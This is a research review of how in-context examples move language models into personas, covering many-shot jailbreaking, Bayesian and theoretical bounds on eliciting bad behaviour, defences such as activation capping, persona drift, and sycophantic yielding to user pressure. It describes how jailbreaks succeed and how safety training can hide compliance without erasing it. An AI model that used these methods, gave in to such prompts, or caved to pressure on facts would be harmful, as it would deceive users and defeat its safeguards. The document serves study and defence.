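Training and context can work against each other, as the persona selection model would predict. Berczi and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on the Hitler facts, then filled its context with an ordinary AI assistant's answers. Those answers restored 68% of the alignment the model had lost after two passes through the training data, but only 14% after five passes.

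## Does safety training change how far context can move a model?

Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches an assistant to refuse harmful requests and behave well. It could protect the assistant from a prompt full of bad examples by lowering the bad persona's starting probability, so that it takes more evidence to shift the model into that persona, or by weakening the effect of each example. As long as the evidence keeps growing with the number of examples, a lower starting probability only delays the shift. Weakening each example could prevent the shift altogether if the examples' total effect never became large enough to overcome the persona's low starting probability.

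### How examples overcome a low prior

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, derived a formula that gives each possibility its own parameter. An ideal reader has to choose between a bad source with prior ρ and a good source with prior 1 − ρ. The bad source produces a particular bad example with probability p, and the good source does so with a lower probability q. After n such examples, Bayes' rule gives the bad source a weight of ρp^n and the good source a weight of (1 − ρ)q^n. The probability of another bad example is the weighted average of p and q:

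[ρp^(n+1) + (1 − ρ)q^(n+1)] / [ρp^n + (1 − ρ)q^n].

The derivation assumes the examples are independent and identical. Real examples vary in how informative they are, so the researchers replace the number of examples, n, with Kn and estimate the efficiency K from the data. Each example then adds K log(p/q) to the log-odds of the bad source. As n grows, the probability of a bad reply levels off at p. Training could therefore also work by lowering p.

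If p = 0.9, q = 0.1 and K = 1, each example multiplies the odds in favor of the bad source by nine. A prior of one in a thousand means odds of 999 to 1 against the bad source, which four examples overcome because 9^4 is 6,561. A prior of one in a million takes seven examples, because 9^7 is about 4.8 million. In the last column of the table, the prior is again one in a thousand, but each example is a tenth as effective.

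| Bad examples | Probability of bad source, prior 1 in 1,000 | Prior 1 in 1,000,000 | Prior 1 in 1,000, K = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 7.5% | 0.008% | 0.16% |
| 4 | 87% | 0.65% | 0.24% |
| 7 | 99.98% | 83% | 0.46% |
| 10 | >99.99% | 99.97% | 0.9% |
| 40 | >99.99% | >99.99% | 87% |

Making the prior a thousand times lower adds only three to the number of examples needed, while making each example a tenth as effective raises that number from 4 to 32. To reach 32 by changing the prior alone, a developer would have to lower it to about 1 in 10^30.

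A low prior protects better if later examples add less than early ones, as in the N* formula for the questionnaire. That formula uses an invented exponent of α = 0.4. If a prior of one in a thousand takes the same number of examples to overcome either way, a prior of one in a million takes 10 examples with the formula, compared with 7 if every example adds the same amount. A prior of 1 in 10^30 takes about 146 instead of 32. The formula's power law comes from *Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024), which studied prompts with hundreds of bad examples. Training against such prompts shifted the whole curve but left its slope unchanged, so the model still gave bad replies after enough additional examples.

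Arora and colleagues' formula predicts well from little data, at least for small transformers trained on artificial text. When fitted to the first 5% of each curve, it predicted the rest with an average error of 4.9% of the mean probability, compared with 6.2% for a power law. With a fifth of the curve or more, the power law did about as well. On seven real assistants with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all four formulas the researchers tried had average errors of 16–17%. A good fit is therefore weak evidence that a model is Bayesian, and Arora and colleagues don't claim that these models are.

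### Suppressing four sources out of five

To see which of the formula's parameters training changes, Arora and colleagues used Xie and colleagues' artificial text, which five hidden Markov models generate in equal shares. They trained transformers of various depths on this text and fitted the formula to how each network responded to examples. The fitted priors were roughly equal, matching the equal shares in the text. Longer examples gave a higher K, which makes sense because they contain more information.

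The researchers then continued training each network on text from just one of the five sources, using between 1% and 100% as much data as in five passes through the original training set. Afterwards, they put examples from the suppressed sources in the context to see whether the networks would return to those sources.

Light training mostly changed the prior. Past a certain amount of training, which was larger for deeper networks, the prior shifted abruptly to the favoured source. Heavier training also lowered p for the suppressed sources, so the networks predicted text from those sources less well even after many examples. This drop in p began at about the same amount of training at every depth. Enough training can therefore damage a network's model of a source, and under the formula no number of examples can fully make up for that damage.

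They also tried direct preference optimization, a common post-training method that teaches a model to prefer one text over another. Each pair contained one text from the favoured source and one from a suppressed source. This changed p for all five sources, and even lowered it for the favoured one. It also distorted the curves, raising the formula's error from 5–7% after the lightest training to 10–14% after the heaviest. The fitted parameters are therefore least reliable after heavy training, when they would be most informative.

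These doses are large compared with ordinary post-training. Arora and colleagues suggest that instruction-tuning may still use too little compute, relative to pretraining, to change more than the prior. If so, using a much larger share of compute for post-training may produce a different result.

### Llama before and after post-training

Arora and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 8B before and after post-training on several datasets. Three were the questionnaires on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism that Bigelow and colleagues also used. Another paired harmful requests with compliant answers, but the researchers measured only the probability of a compliant opening phrase. Post-training lowered the prior on all the unsafe behaviours, but enough examples still brought the model's fitted belief close to certainty. The researchers conclude that post-training only changes the prior.

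The researchers' own fitted values don't quite support the word "merely". The table gives two values of p for each questionnaire because the researchers fitted the trait and its opposite together.

| Dataset | K before | K after | p before | p after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machiavellianism | 0.160 | 0.067 | 0.62, 0.61 | 1.00, 0.99 |
| Narcissism | 0.109 | 0.026 | 0.62, 0.53 | 1.00, 0.98 |
| Psychopathy | 0.155 | 0.064 | 0.61, 0.63 | 1.00, 0.99 |
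| Harmful requests | 0.015 | 0.035 | 0.85 | 0.39 |

On the questionnaires, K fell by a factor of between 2.4 and 4.2, which would look protective on its own, but p also rose from around 0.6 to nearly 1, and the evidence in each example also depends on p/q. For psychopathy, I estimate roughly that each example provided 0.07 nats of evidence before post-training and 0.27 nats afterwards, about four times as much. This estimate uses the lower p in each pair and assumes that the opposite character gives the same answer with probability 1 − p. Perhaps the evidence grew because the original model was poor at working out the questionnaire from examples.

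For harmful requests, p fell by more than half, so the probability of a compliant opening would level off much lower than before. This could provide protection that a lower prior doesn't. However, the formula fits this dataset poorly, with an error of 19% for the post-trained model compared with about 2% for the questionnaires. Different combinations of ρ, K, p and q can also produce similar curves, so none of these values directly measures what post-training did.

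### A guarantee for the attacker

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove that a prompt can always bring out a bad behaviour if certain assumptions hold. They score each sentence from −1 for very bad to +1 for very good, and split the model's probability distribution into a bad component with prior ρ and a good one with prior 1 − ρ. The proof makes three main assumptions:

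- The bad component has a prior above zero.
- However long the text already is, each further sentence from the bad component adds on average more than β nats of evidence for it.
- The bad component's average score stays at or below some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.

Some prompt then brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε, for any small ε, and its length in sentences is

[log(1/ρ) + log(1/ε) + log 4] / β.

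This is close to the ideal reader's formula from earlier, with sentences in place of tokens.

For Llama models and traits such as agreeableness, Wolf and colleagues estimate that log(1/ρ) is between 18 and 30 and that β is between 5 and 20 nats per sentence. With ε = 0.1, the formula gives a prompt length of one to seven sentences, or roughly 20 to 135 tokens at 20 tokens a sentence. In their experiment on Llama 2 13B chat, the estimated ratio of log(1/ρ) to β was three sentences, and the model began to behave badly at a similar length.

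The researchers also prove that most sufficiently long texts from the bad component would work. Given their estimates of how much the evidence varies, 5 to 40 sentences are enough for a 90% chance of success. Two common precautions increase the required length but don't remove the guarantee. Choosing the best of 100 replies adds 4.6 nats to the deficit, which less than one extra sentence can offset if β is 5 or more. A protective system prompt increases the number of sentences required in proportion to its length, although in the experiment it delayed the change by only about one sentence.

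The estimates of β are probably too high for many purposes. Nobody can extract the bad component from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues substituted a copy of the model trained on statements that express the bad behaviour. Such a copy also picks up the statements' style and format, so some of the 5 to 20 nats may reflect how the sentences are written rather than the character they express. By comparison, a telling "Yes" in the questionnaire was worth about 1.6 nats.

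When Wolf and colleagues repeated the measurement on a model without safety training, β was about five times smaller, which they take as a hint that safety training lowers the prior of bad behaviour but increases the effect of each bad sentence. Arora and colleagues' formula provides a possible reason. If training lowers q, the good assistant's chance of giving a bad reply, then each bad reply is stronger evidence that the speaker is someone else. In the worked case, lowering the prior from one in a thousand to one in a million raised the number of examples needed from four to seven. If training also lowers q from 0.1 to 0.01, each example multiplies the odds by 90, and four examples are enough again.

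### Does the guarantee apply to deployed systems?

In theory, a model can always be split into two components. The assumption that each further sentence adds evidence at the same rate is more doubtful, since later examples in the questionnaire experiments added less than early ones. Wolf and colleagues also have a version of the result in which the evidence per sentence shrinks as a power of the text's length, so slower growth requires a longer prompt but doesn't protect the model. The model would be protected if the total evidence stopped growing or if the prompt's length were limited.

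Context windows impose such a limit, but modern ones are too long for it to help much. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has room for about 4,100 questionnaire shots. These would supply about 147 nats under the N* formula with the invented values γ = 1 and α = 0.4. A full window would then fail to produce the persona only if its prior were below about 1 in 10^64, whereas Wolf and colleagues' estimates correspond to priors between about 1 in 10^8 and 1 in 10^13. A developer could instead accept only short prompts. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) notes that limiting the window would stop this kind of attack entirely, but users would lose the benefits of long inputs.

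The theorem also treats the prompt as one continuous text, whereas a deployed assistant receives text divided into turns labelled by speaker. It may treat bad examples in a user's message as evidence about someone else, as Llama 3.3 70B did with the facts about Hitler. Examples treated this way have a β near zero as evidence about the assistant's own character, however shocking they are. But a chat model doesn't always separate the speakers correctly, particularly when a user's message imitates the format of a conversation.

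Finally, the guarantee covers only the next sentence from a fixed model. A developer can run other software to check the input before the model reads it, or the reply before the user does. Anthropic reports that classifying and modifying prompts cut the success rate of one attack from 61% to 2%. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since the model never receives the original prompt. But the filter can make mistakes, and Anthropic says it is still studying how such methods affect its models' usefulness.

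### Training on long runs of bad examples

Safety training usually shows the assistant behaving well from the start of a conversation. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on conversations in which up to 65 bad replies come before a good one. In these conversations, only the final, good reply counted towards the training loss. The roughly 4,000 training examples also included ordinary conversations and number puzzles to preserve the model's other abilities. Two other language models then judged whether its replies to new requests were appropriate. Where the judges disagreed, the table gives both figures.

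| Bad examples in prompt | Insults, before training | Insults, after | Harmful requests, before | Harmful requests, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98% | 97–98% | 92–95% | 96–98% |
| 4 | 58% | 98% | 93–96% | 96–98% |
| 48 | 3–4% | 97–100% | 54–56% | 98% |

Before safety training, four examples were enough to make the model insult users in about 40% of replies, while four compliant answers to harmful requests had almost no effect. After training, 48 examples of either kind had no visible effect.

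Ackerman and Panickssery also measured how quickly bad replies became more likely as the number of examples grew. Training slowed this increase on all four of their datasets, and on three of them extra examples no longer made bad replies more likely. This differs from the result of Anil and colleagues. Ackerman and Panickssery attribute the difference to training examples in which the bad conversation uses unfamiliar labels for its speakers. Without those examples, the protection didn't extend beyond the training set.

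An ideal reader would respond to this training in the same way. If the training data contain good assistants whose conversations begin with dozens of bad replies, the reader can no longer use a run of bad replies to tell a good assistant from a bad one. In the formula, q rises towards p, so each example becomes weaker evidence. Training only on good behaviour lowers q, which makes each example stronger evidence.

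The protection may fail in longer prompts. On the main set of harmful requests, the curve still sloped slightly after training, and Ackerman and Panickssery estimate that bad replies would begin at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens. They give the model's context window as 8,192 tokens, a quarter of that length, but Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has a window of about 128,000 tokens, so such a prompt would fit easily. The study tested only up to 48 examples, so it is unclear whether the training prevented the shift on those requests or delayed it until longer prompts.

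The side effects were small. The retrained model refused fewer harmless requests than the original and could still learn a new task from examples. But in long ordinary conversations, the judges preferred the original model's replies 53% of the time and the retrained model's about 20% of the time.

Other training methods have given less protection. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that train a model on multi-turn safety data. It measured the share of harmful requests that succeeded after many bad examples.

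| Model | No defence | After multi-turn safety training | One refusal added at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 63.5% | 25–28% | 4.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 39.5% | 14.5–16.5% | 3.5% |
| GPT-4o | 10.2% | – | 4.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.5% | – | 4.2% |

The safety training more than halved the success rate, but one of the two methods also made Llama refuse 28% of harmless requests on a standard test, up from 9%. It is unclear how many examples these figures reflect, because the paper reports Qwen's 39.5% as the result for 32 examples in one place and for 256 in another, where the result for 32 is 22%.

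Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o resisted long runs of examples fairly well without any added defence. They were much weaker against attacks that escalate gradually over several turns, which succeeded 57% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 46% against GPT-4o on the same set of requests. Gradual conversations contain few blatantly bad replies, so training a model to resist long runs of such replies may not protect it. Newer models may do better against both kinds of attack.

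### Adding good evidence to the prompt

The last column of that table comes from a defence that leaves the model unchanged. Chen and colleagues added one fixed example of a refusal after the user's request. On Llama, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time with the refusal at the end of the prompt, compared with 42.5% with it in the middle and 58% with it at the start. If only the number of examples mattered, one good example should have little effect against 32 or more bad ones.

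An ideal reader who thought order irrelevant would have given the same answer in all three cases. The result better fits a model that gives recent evidence much more weight, as Llama did with coin tosses. Alternatively, the model may copy a refusal that comes immediately before its reply. If so, it copies selectively, because refusals of harmless requests rose only from 9.0% to 9.2% on one test and from 8.0% to 8.4% on another.

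Chen and colleagues explain the attack differently. They argue that reading bad examples has nearly the same effect on a model's activations as briefly training on them, and that the refusal acts as a training step in the opposite direction. In two small models, the internal state for a fixed harmful request moved steadily as the number of examples rose from 1 to 16. But their formula averages the effects of the examples instead of adding them, so it doesn't by itself explain why more examples push the model further.

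Developers more often put protective text at the start, in the system prompt. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of protective prompt in *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks*. A role prompt describes the model as a safe and harmless assistant, while a task prompt gives it the job of responding safely. They tested both against six known jailbreaks, none of which relies on a long run of examples. On one benchmark, five small models gave safe replies an average of 75% of the time without either prompt, 95% with the role prompt and 91% with the task prompt.

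Wang and colleagues then added three examples, either of ordinary questions and answers or of refusals. They report that the examples make role prompts more effective by reinforcing the model's role as a safe assistant, but make task prompts less effective by distracting the model from its instructions. The next table compares their headline figures with averages over more of their data.

| Prompt and examples | Headline change in safe replies (points) | All five models, same benchmark | All four benchmarks |
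|---|---|---|---|
| Role, ordinary answers | +2.0 | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Role, refusals | +2.2 | −0.9 | −0.9 |
| Task, ordinary answers | −6.6 | −6.6 | −3.0 |
| Task, refusals | −8.7 | −8.7 | −4.0 |

The main figures for role prompts leave out the one model that reasons step by step, while those for task prompts include it. With that model included, the benefit to role prompts disappears. The losses for task prompts are more consistent, but they vary so much between models and benchmarks that their size is uncertain. The reasoning model also fits the Bayesian explanation poorly, because three refusals after a role prompt made its replies 13 points less safe. As with other personas, a sentence naming the safe assistant produced most of the effect, and examples of its behaviour added little.

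### Can training remove a behaviour?

The theorem of Wolf and colleagues gives no guarantee if the bad component's prior is exactly zero. A language model assigns every possible text some probability, so training can't make that prior exactly zero. Training could still destroy the knowledge that a bad persona needs, as heavy training began to do in the toy models. A model that had lost the ability to write a working computer virus might take on a criminal's voice after enough examples but still couldn't write one.

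Post-training seems to change more than the assistant's manner. In *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn*, Jord Nguyen (2026) found that the assistant's preference for harmless tasks also affects what the model predicts a user will write, which shouldn't happen if the assistant were only a character that the model plays in its own turns. The effect was close to zero before post-training, appeared afterwards in several families of open models, and was stronger in larger ones. But narrow further training could shift it, even without training on users' turns, so the preference is widespread in the model but not permanent.

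Refusals are a poor test of whether a behaviour has gone. *DANGERLENS* (2026) compares models that refuse harmful requests at similar rates after safety training, though some had earlier learned to comply with them. When the researchers trained all the models on harmful examples again, those with the earlier exposure started complying sooner at all three model sizes tested, so the safety training had hidden the difference without erasing it. This experiment changed the models' weights, so it doesn't show whether the same models would also comply after fewer examples in a prompt.

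## Does a persona last once the context has brought it in?

Whether a persona lasts depends partly on whether the model treats the speaker as fixed or as liable to change at any moment, because this affects how much weight earlier text should get.

### Fixed and switching speakers

An ideal reader of a nonergodic source assumes that the same source wrote the whole text, so it keeps every piece of evidence at full weight. If 1,000 tokens have favoured a new persona, undoing their effect takes about 1,000 equally strong tokens that favour the old one. Neutral text makes no difference, however long it is.

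A second reader allows for a probability h, at each token, that the source has just switched. Glaze, Kable and Gold (2015), in *Normative evidence accumulation in unpredictable environments*, derived the ideal rule for two sources that can replace each other. Before adding the evidence from the next token, the reader changes the old log-odds L to

ψ = L + log[(1 − h)/h + e^(−L)] − log[(1 − h)/h + e^L].

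If L is close to zero, ψ is about (1 − 2h)L, so the reader forgets a small fraction at each step. If L is large, ψ levels off at log[(1 − h)/h], because even a reader who was certain about the last token has to allow for a switch since then. As h approaches zero, this limit grows without bound and the reader behaves like the first reader.

For h = 0.001, the limit is 6.9 nats. With the coins that land heads 60% and 40% of the time, a toss provides 0.081 nats on average, so at most about 85 contrary tosses cancel all the evidence the reader has carried forward, however long the earlier text was. In the table, every toss provides exactly the average, and the reader starts from even odds.

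| Tosses for the new source | Contrary tosses needed, fixed source | Log-odds reached, switching source (nats) | Contrary tosses needed, switching source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 0.8 | 10 |
| 100 | 100 | 4.4 | 46 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4.4 | 46 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 4.4 | 46 |

The log-odds stop rising at 4.4 because each toss then adds only as much as the reader loses by allowing for a switch. Stronger evidence would bring them closer to the limit. The limit changes slowly with h, and making switches a thousand times rarer only doubles it, to 13.8 nats.

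The two sources in this example replace each other equally often. In a chatbot, switches might nearly always lead back to the usual assistant. A persona would then fade over neutral text, even without evidence against it. If the chance of returning to the assistant is 0.001 per token and the persona never comes back by itself, the persona's probability halves about every 700 tokens.

Earlier results already suggest that large models don't treat the speaker as fixed. On the log-odds scale, the single refusal that Chen and colleagues added to a long run of bad examples was worth about 3.7 nats at the end of the prompt and 0.2 at the start, whereas a fixed-source reader would weigh it equally in both places. (This is only a rough conversion from the attack's success rates, which are averages over many requests.)

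### Drift away from the assistant

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduces a way to track a model's persona from one reply to the next. The researchers had Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B play 275 roles, such as a consultant, a bard and a ghost. Each model gave 1,200 replies per role, answering 240 questions under each of five prompts. The researchers averaged the model's activations over the replies in which it fully took on a role, and did the same for its replies as the ordinary assistant. The Assistant Axis is the line from the average role to the assistant. To place a new reply on it, they average the activations over the reply's tokens and measure how far along the line that average lies.

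They then recorded 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with another model playing the user. The models stayed near the assistant's end of the axis during coding and writing tasks, but moved well away from it in therapy-like conversations and in discussions of whether AI is conscious. All three models did this with each of three different models playing the user, even though the simulated users weren't trying to jailbreak them.

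To find out what drives the drift, Lu and colleagues converted 15,000 user messages into numerical summaries of their meaning. The latest message explained 53–77% of the variation in the next reply's position on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the position had moved since the previous reply. This suggests that the position mostly follows the current message, as it would for a reader who expects frequent switches. If each emotional message instead pushed the model a little further from the assistant, the message should have predicted the movement well.

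However, a user's tenth message responds to the nine replies before it, so it depends partly on the earlier conversation. Sending an identical message after different conversations would be a cleaner test. The position may reflect the subject as well as the persona. A kind reply to someone in distress could lie further from the average assistant reply than a debugging tip does, even if the same character wrote both.

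Drift still matters for safety. In another test, the first turn gave Qwen a role and an unrelated question, and the second made a harmful request. The further the first reply was from the assistant persona, the more often Qwen complied with the harmful request (correlations of 0.39–0.52). The role also mattered, since Qwen complied more often as a demon than as an angel at a similar distance.

Lu and colleagues reduced the harm by limiting the activations. Their method intervenes only when the position along the axis falls below a threshold, adding just enough of the axis direction to bring it back. They set the threshold at the 25th percentile of the positions in their role-playing data, which is close to the assistant's average, and applied it in 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. This cut harmful replies to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on four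 tests of general ability. They chose the setting that did best on these same tests, so the benefit on new jailbreaks may be smaller.

### Personas that fade

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) is an early study of the opposite problem, in which a model loses a persona or instruction it is supposed to keep. The researchers gave two copies of Llama 2 70B different system prompts, such as "Always reply in French", and let them talk for eight rounds. At each round, they replaced one copy's incoming message with a test question and scored the answer automatically. Across 200 of these conversations, the model gradually stopped following its own instruction and began to follow its partner's, even though it had seen only the partner's messages and not the instruction itself. Llama 2 is now old, but *Prompting Against Persona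 Drift* (2026) cites newer work in which compliance also falls as conversations get longer, across several model architectures.

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tracked personas through conversations of more than 100 rounds. They used system prompts to give seven models, including Gemini 2.5 Flash, the personas of eight fictional characters, such as the computer HAL 9000 and the vampire Lestat. In some conversations, an interviewer asked the character about its life and opinions. In others, the messages were ordinary requests from real users, such as one for a shortbread recipe. The researchers cut each conversation off at ten points and asked the same test questions at each point.

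During the ordinary requests, the models' replies were measurably less faithful to the character by round 7 and never recovered. In the interviews, the loss became significant only in the last rounds. As the personas faded, the models' personality scores moved towards those of the same models without a persona rather than becoming erratic, and the models refused more harmful requests. By the end, the number of word patterns that distinguished a persona's answers from the ordinary assistant's had fallen by 41%. Larger models kept their personas better, but even the largest lost some of them.

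If a model treats the whole conversation as coming from one fixed source, a hundred rounds of recipes and travel plans should make it lose a persona only if those rounds are evidence against the persona. They may have been, since a user who asks only for practical help probably wants an ordinary assistant. The result also fits a model that predicts the speaker will revert to the assistant. An interview would offset that reversion by continuing to supply evidence for the character, while a recipe supplies little.

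Lu and colleagues' models drifted away from the assistant and these models moved towards it, but in both cases the replies moved towards the character that fit the recent messages. That character is the usual assistant when a user requests a shortbread recipe, but not when the discussion is about the model's inner life.

### The model's own replies as evidence

A chatbot's replies become part of its context, so replies written in a persona could add evidence for that persona and help it last. But for a Bayesian reader who assumes a fixed source, the replies don't change the persona's probability on average, because of the martingale property.

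This holds only if the model samples its replies according to their probabilities. Suppose the manipulator says "Yes" to each question 80% of the time and the assistant 20% of the time. If the manipulator starts with a probability of 60%, the chance of a "Yes" is 56%. A model set to choose the most likely answer will say "Yes" every time. Treating that answer as evidence raises the manipulator's probability to 86%, and a second "Yes" raises it to 96%. The persona with a small lead therefore takes over in every conversation. Many experiments always choose the most likely answer because it makes the results repeatable.

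*Old Habits Die Hard* treats a conversation as a chain with two states, such as refusing and not refusing. Its simulated conversations had 20 turns, counting both sides. On one set of harmful requests, three open models refused 90% of the time if they had refused the previous request, and 33% if they hadn't. The difference, 0.57, measures how much carries over from one reply to the next. If only the previous reply matters, the effect of a refusal shrinks by that factor with each reply and falls to about 6% of its original size after five. For errors on trivia questions, the factor was only about 0.12, so almost nothing was left after two replies.

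Even these figures may overstate the effect of the model's own replies, because the researchers placed similar questions next to each other. A model that refuses one request is likely to refuse a similar one, regardless of its earlier replies. When the researchers shuffled the questions, the carryover shrank.

Conversations between models are a stronger test of self-reinforcement, since no human redirects them. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) had two copies of the same model debate 20 controversial subjects, usually for 20 turns. The debates began in similar ways but ended in a style particular to each model. Repeated runs of the same debate ended similarly, and so did discussions in which neither copy had a side to defend. If the copies were only amplifying chance differences, the runs should have ended differently. Self-reinforcement therefore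 seems to strengthen tendencies that a model already has.

When different models debated, each moved towards its partner's style, but not equally. Claude Haiku strongly influenced others, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced. Ko and Geiping also cite Anthropic's finding that more than 90% of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to mystical symbols. One proposed explanation is that each copy returns a slightly stronger version of the other's positive tone. These studies mainly measure how the models write, so they don't show whether values converge in the same way.

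### Old text that weakens or drops out

A transformer combines information from earlier tokens by giving each a share of its attention, and the shares add up to one. As a conversation grows, that fixed total is divided between the system prompt and more and more other text. Li and colleagues measured the system prompt's share in one part of a smaller Llama 2 model. It stayed roughly constant while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply between turns.

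They point out that the drop in attention and the loss of the instruction were only correlated. To test whether more attention would help, they raised the system prompt's share of attention to a power between 0 and 1 and reduced the other shares to match. A power of one half, for example, turns a share of 4% into 20%. The model then followed its instruction better but scored lower on a test of general knowledge. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better in later rounds. These remedies don't prove that fading attention caused the drift, because a stronger instruction could offset drift from any cause.

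Text also stops affecting a model once it leaves the context window, but this can't explain the results of Luz de Araujo and colleagues. The longest conversations for each model ran to between 60,000 and 110,000 tokens, and every model's window had room for more. Commercial coding tools often replace the older part of a session with a summary long before the window is full. This is called compaction, and one might expect it to remove a persona that the older text had brought in.

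*ContextEcho* tested this on 57 real programming sessions. The researchers copied the context at various points, set the coding task aside, and asked the model a question such as "What's your favorite programming language?" A model might say it has no preferences in a fresh chat but choose Python after a long session. The study scored how assistant-like the model's manner was on a scale from 0 to 3. In one session of 1,242 user turns, 17 of 23 models scored at least 0.3 points lower than they did after meaningless text of the same length.

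In all the sessions, the drift was there at the first measurement and didn't grow afterwards. Compaction made almost no difference, with an average change of −0.03 points over 169 cases, probably because the drift never depended on the session's details. Shuffled text from the session, or a session on unrelated work, shifted the models' manner by a similar amount, and the summary left after compaction is still about coding.

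The size of the drift is uncertain. It averaged only 0.165 points across the 57 sessions, and the five judge models disagreed even about its direction. In a later extension of the study, recent models differed widely, with Claude Opus 5 drifting by 1.20 points and GPT-6 hardly at all.

Behaviour levels off whether or not the source is assumed to switch, so drift that stops growing isn't evidence for a switching source. A switching source does put a limit on the log-odds. But even if the log-odds keep rising, another thousand tokens of evidence can't visibly change the replies once a persona has a probability of 99%. The two assumptions differ in how much text it takes to bring the old persona back.

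### Bringing the old persona back

*ContextEcho* tested a simple way to reverse the drift: inserting an exchange of about 78 tokens that reminded the model it was an AI and gave an example reply consisting of only a command. Afterwards, nearly every model scored close to the maximum for assistant-like manner, with no measurable decline over the stretch tested. But the reminder also stated that the model has no aesthetic preferences, which practically answers some of the test questions, and it raised the scores even of models that had barely drifted. The exchange therefore works as a new instruction, so the result can't show how much of the earlier influence remained.

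Ordinary requests can also bring back the assistant persona. Lu and colleagues describe a conversation in which the user's first message told Qwen to act as a broker of insider information, and the model complied with several unethical requests. The user then asked for everyday explanations, such as how a hobby trader should do research. After enough of these, Qwen's position on the axis returned to the assistant's normal range. When the user next asked how to get a fake passport, the model refused in half of the repeated runs, so the return was incomplete. This evidence comes from a single conversation.

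The most systematic test of reversal concerns false claims rather than personas. In *Reset Is Not Recovery*, Shnaidman (2026) had a simulated user insist on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, with growing force over several turns, then withdraw the pressure in various ways. The test paired seven open models with two sets of 500 questions, for 14 combinations. A combination counted as recovered only if the model's answers closely matched those it gave without pressure.

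| What followed the pressure | Combinations that recovered (of 14) |
|---|---|
| The user asks the model to ignore it | 2 |
| The user admits the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A system message tells the model to ignore it | 2 |
| The model checks its own answer | 3 |
| A neutral summary replaces the conversation | 11 |
| A restatement of the task replaces the conversation | 12 |
| The conversation is gone | 14 |

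The criterion is strict, so some failures were small. On one set of questions, Qwen2.5-7B gave the wrong answer a probability of 10% without pressure, 93% under pressure and 11% after a request to ignore the pressure. In other cases, the model hardly recovered. On the harder set, Mistral-7B's probabilities were 9%, 92% and 75%.

In the five combinations with the largest effects, Shnaidman also removed the pressure one turn at a time. With all the pressure in place, the wrong answer's probability after a reset was 46 percentage points above its normal level. Removing the most forceful turn lowered this increase to 41 points, and removing the two most forceful lowered it to 28. Only removing all the pressure brought it to zero. The early, milder turns still had an effect after stronger ones had followed, which suggests that the model doesn't attend only to the latest message.

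Yet new evidence could overcome the pressure even with the whole conversation left in place. When Shnaidman added a block of reliable information, the models chose the user's wrong answer 4% of the time, compared with 41% after a simple request to ignore it. This is a best case, because the information came from the test's own answer key. Still, the result suggests that telling a model what to believe works better than telling it what to disregard. For personas, the equivalent would be to describe the assistant again instead of asking the model to drop the character.

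The comparison with personas is limited because a model can give false answers about toads and frogs while remaining the same polite assistant. The conversations also included the model's own answers, some of which agreed with the user, and Shnaidman notes that the experiment can't separate the effect of the user's insistence from that of the model's consistency with its earlier answers.

No study covered here varies how long a persona has been in place and then measures how much contrary text it takes to remove it. The questionnaire of Bigelow and colleagues would suit such an experiment. Researchers could give a model 32, 128 or 512 answers from a psychopath, then count how many answers from the ordinary assistant it takes to cancel them. Leaving aside the assistant's initial advantage, if the source is assumed to be fixed and every answer counts equally, 512 psychopath answers would take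 512 assistant answers to cancel. If later answers count for less because of their position, as in one reading of the N* formula with α = 0.4, it would take about 2.2 times as many, or roughly 1,100. If the source is assumed to be able to switch partway through, the number needed would stop growing once the run of psychopath answers was long enough.

The experiment would need a control that replaces the assistant's answers with neutral text of the same length, to separate the effect of forgetting from that of contrary evidence. Another version could let the model write its own answers, which would show how far a persona sustains itself. Once the model was answering as the assistant again, the researchers could add more psychopathic answers. If the persona came back after fewer answers than it needed the first time, the earlier evidence would have had a lasting effect that didn't show in the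 model's ordinary behaviour.
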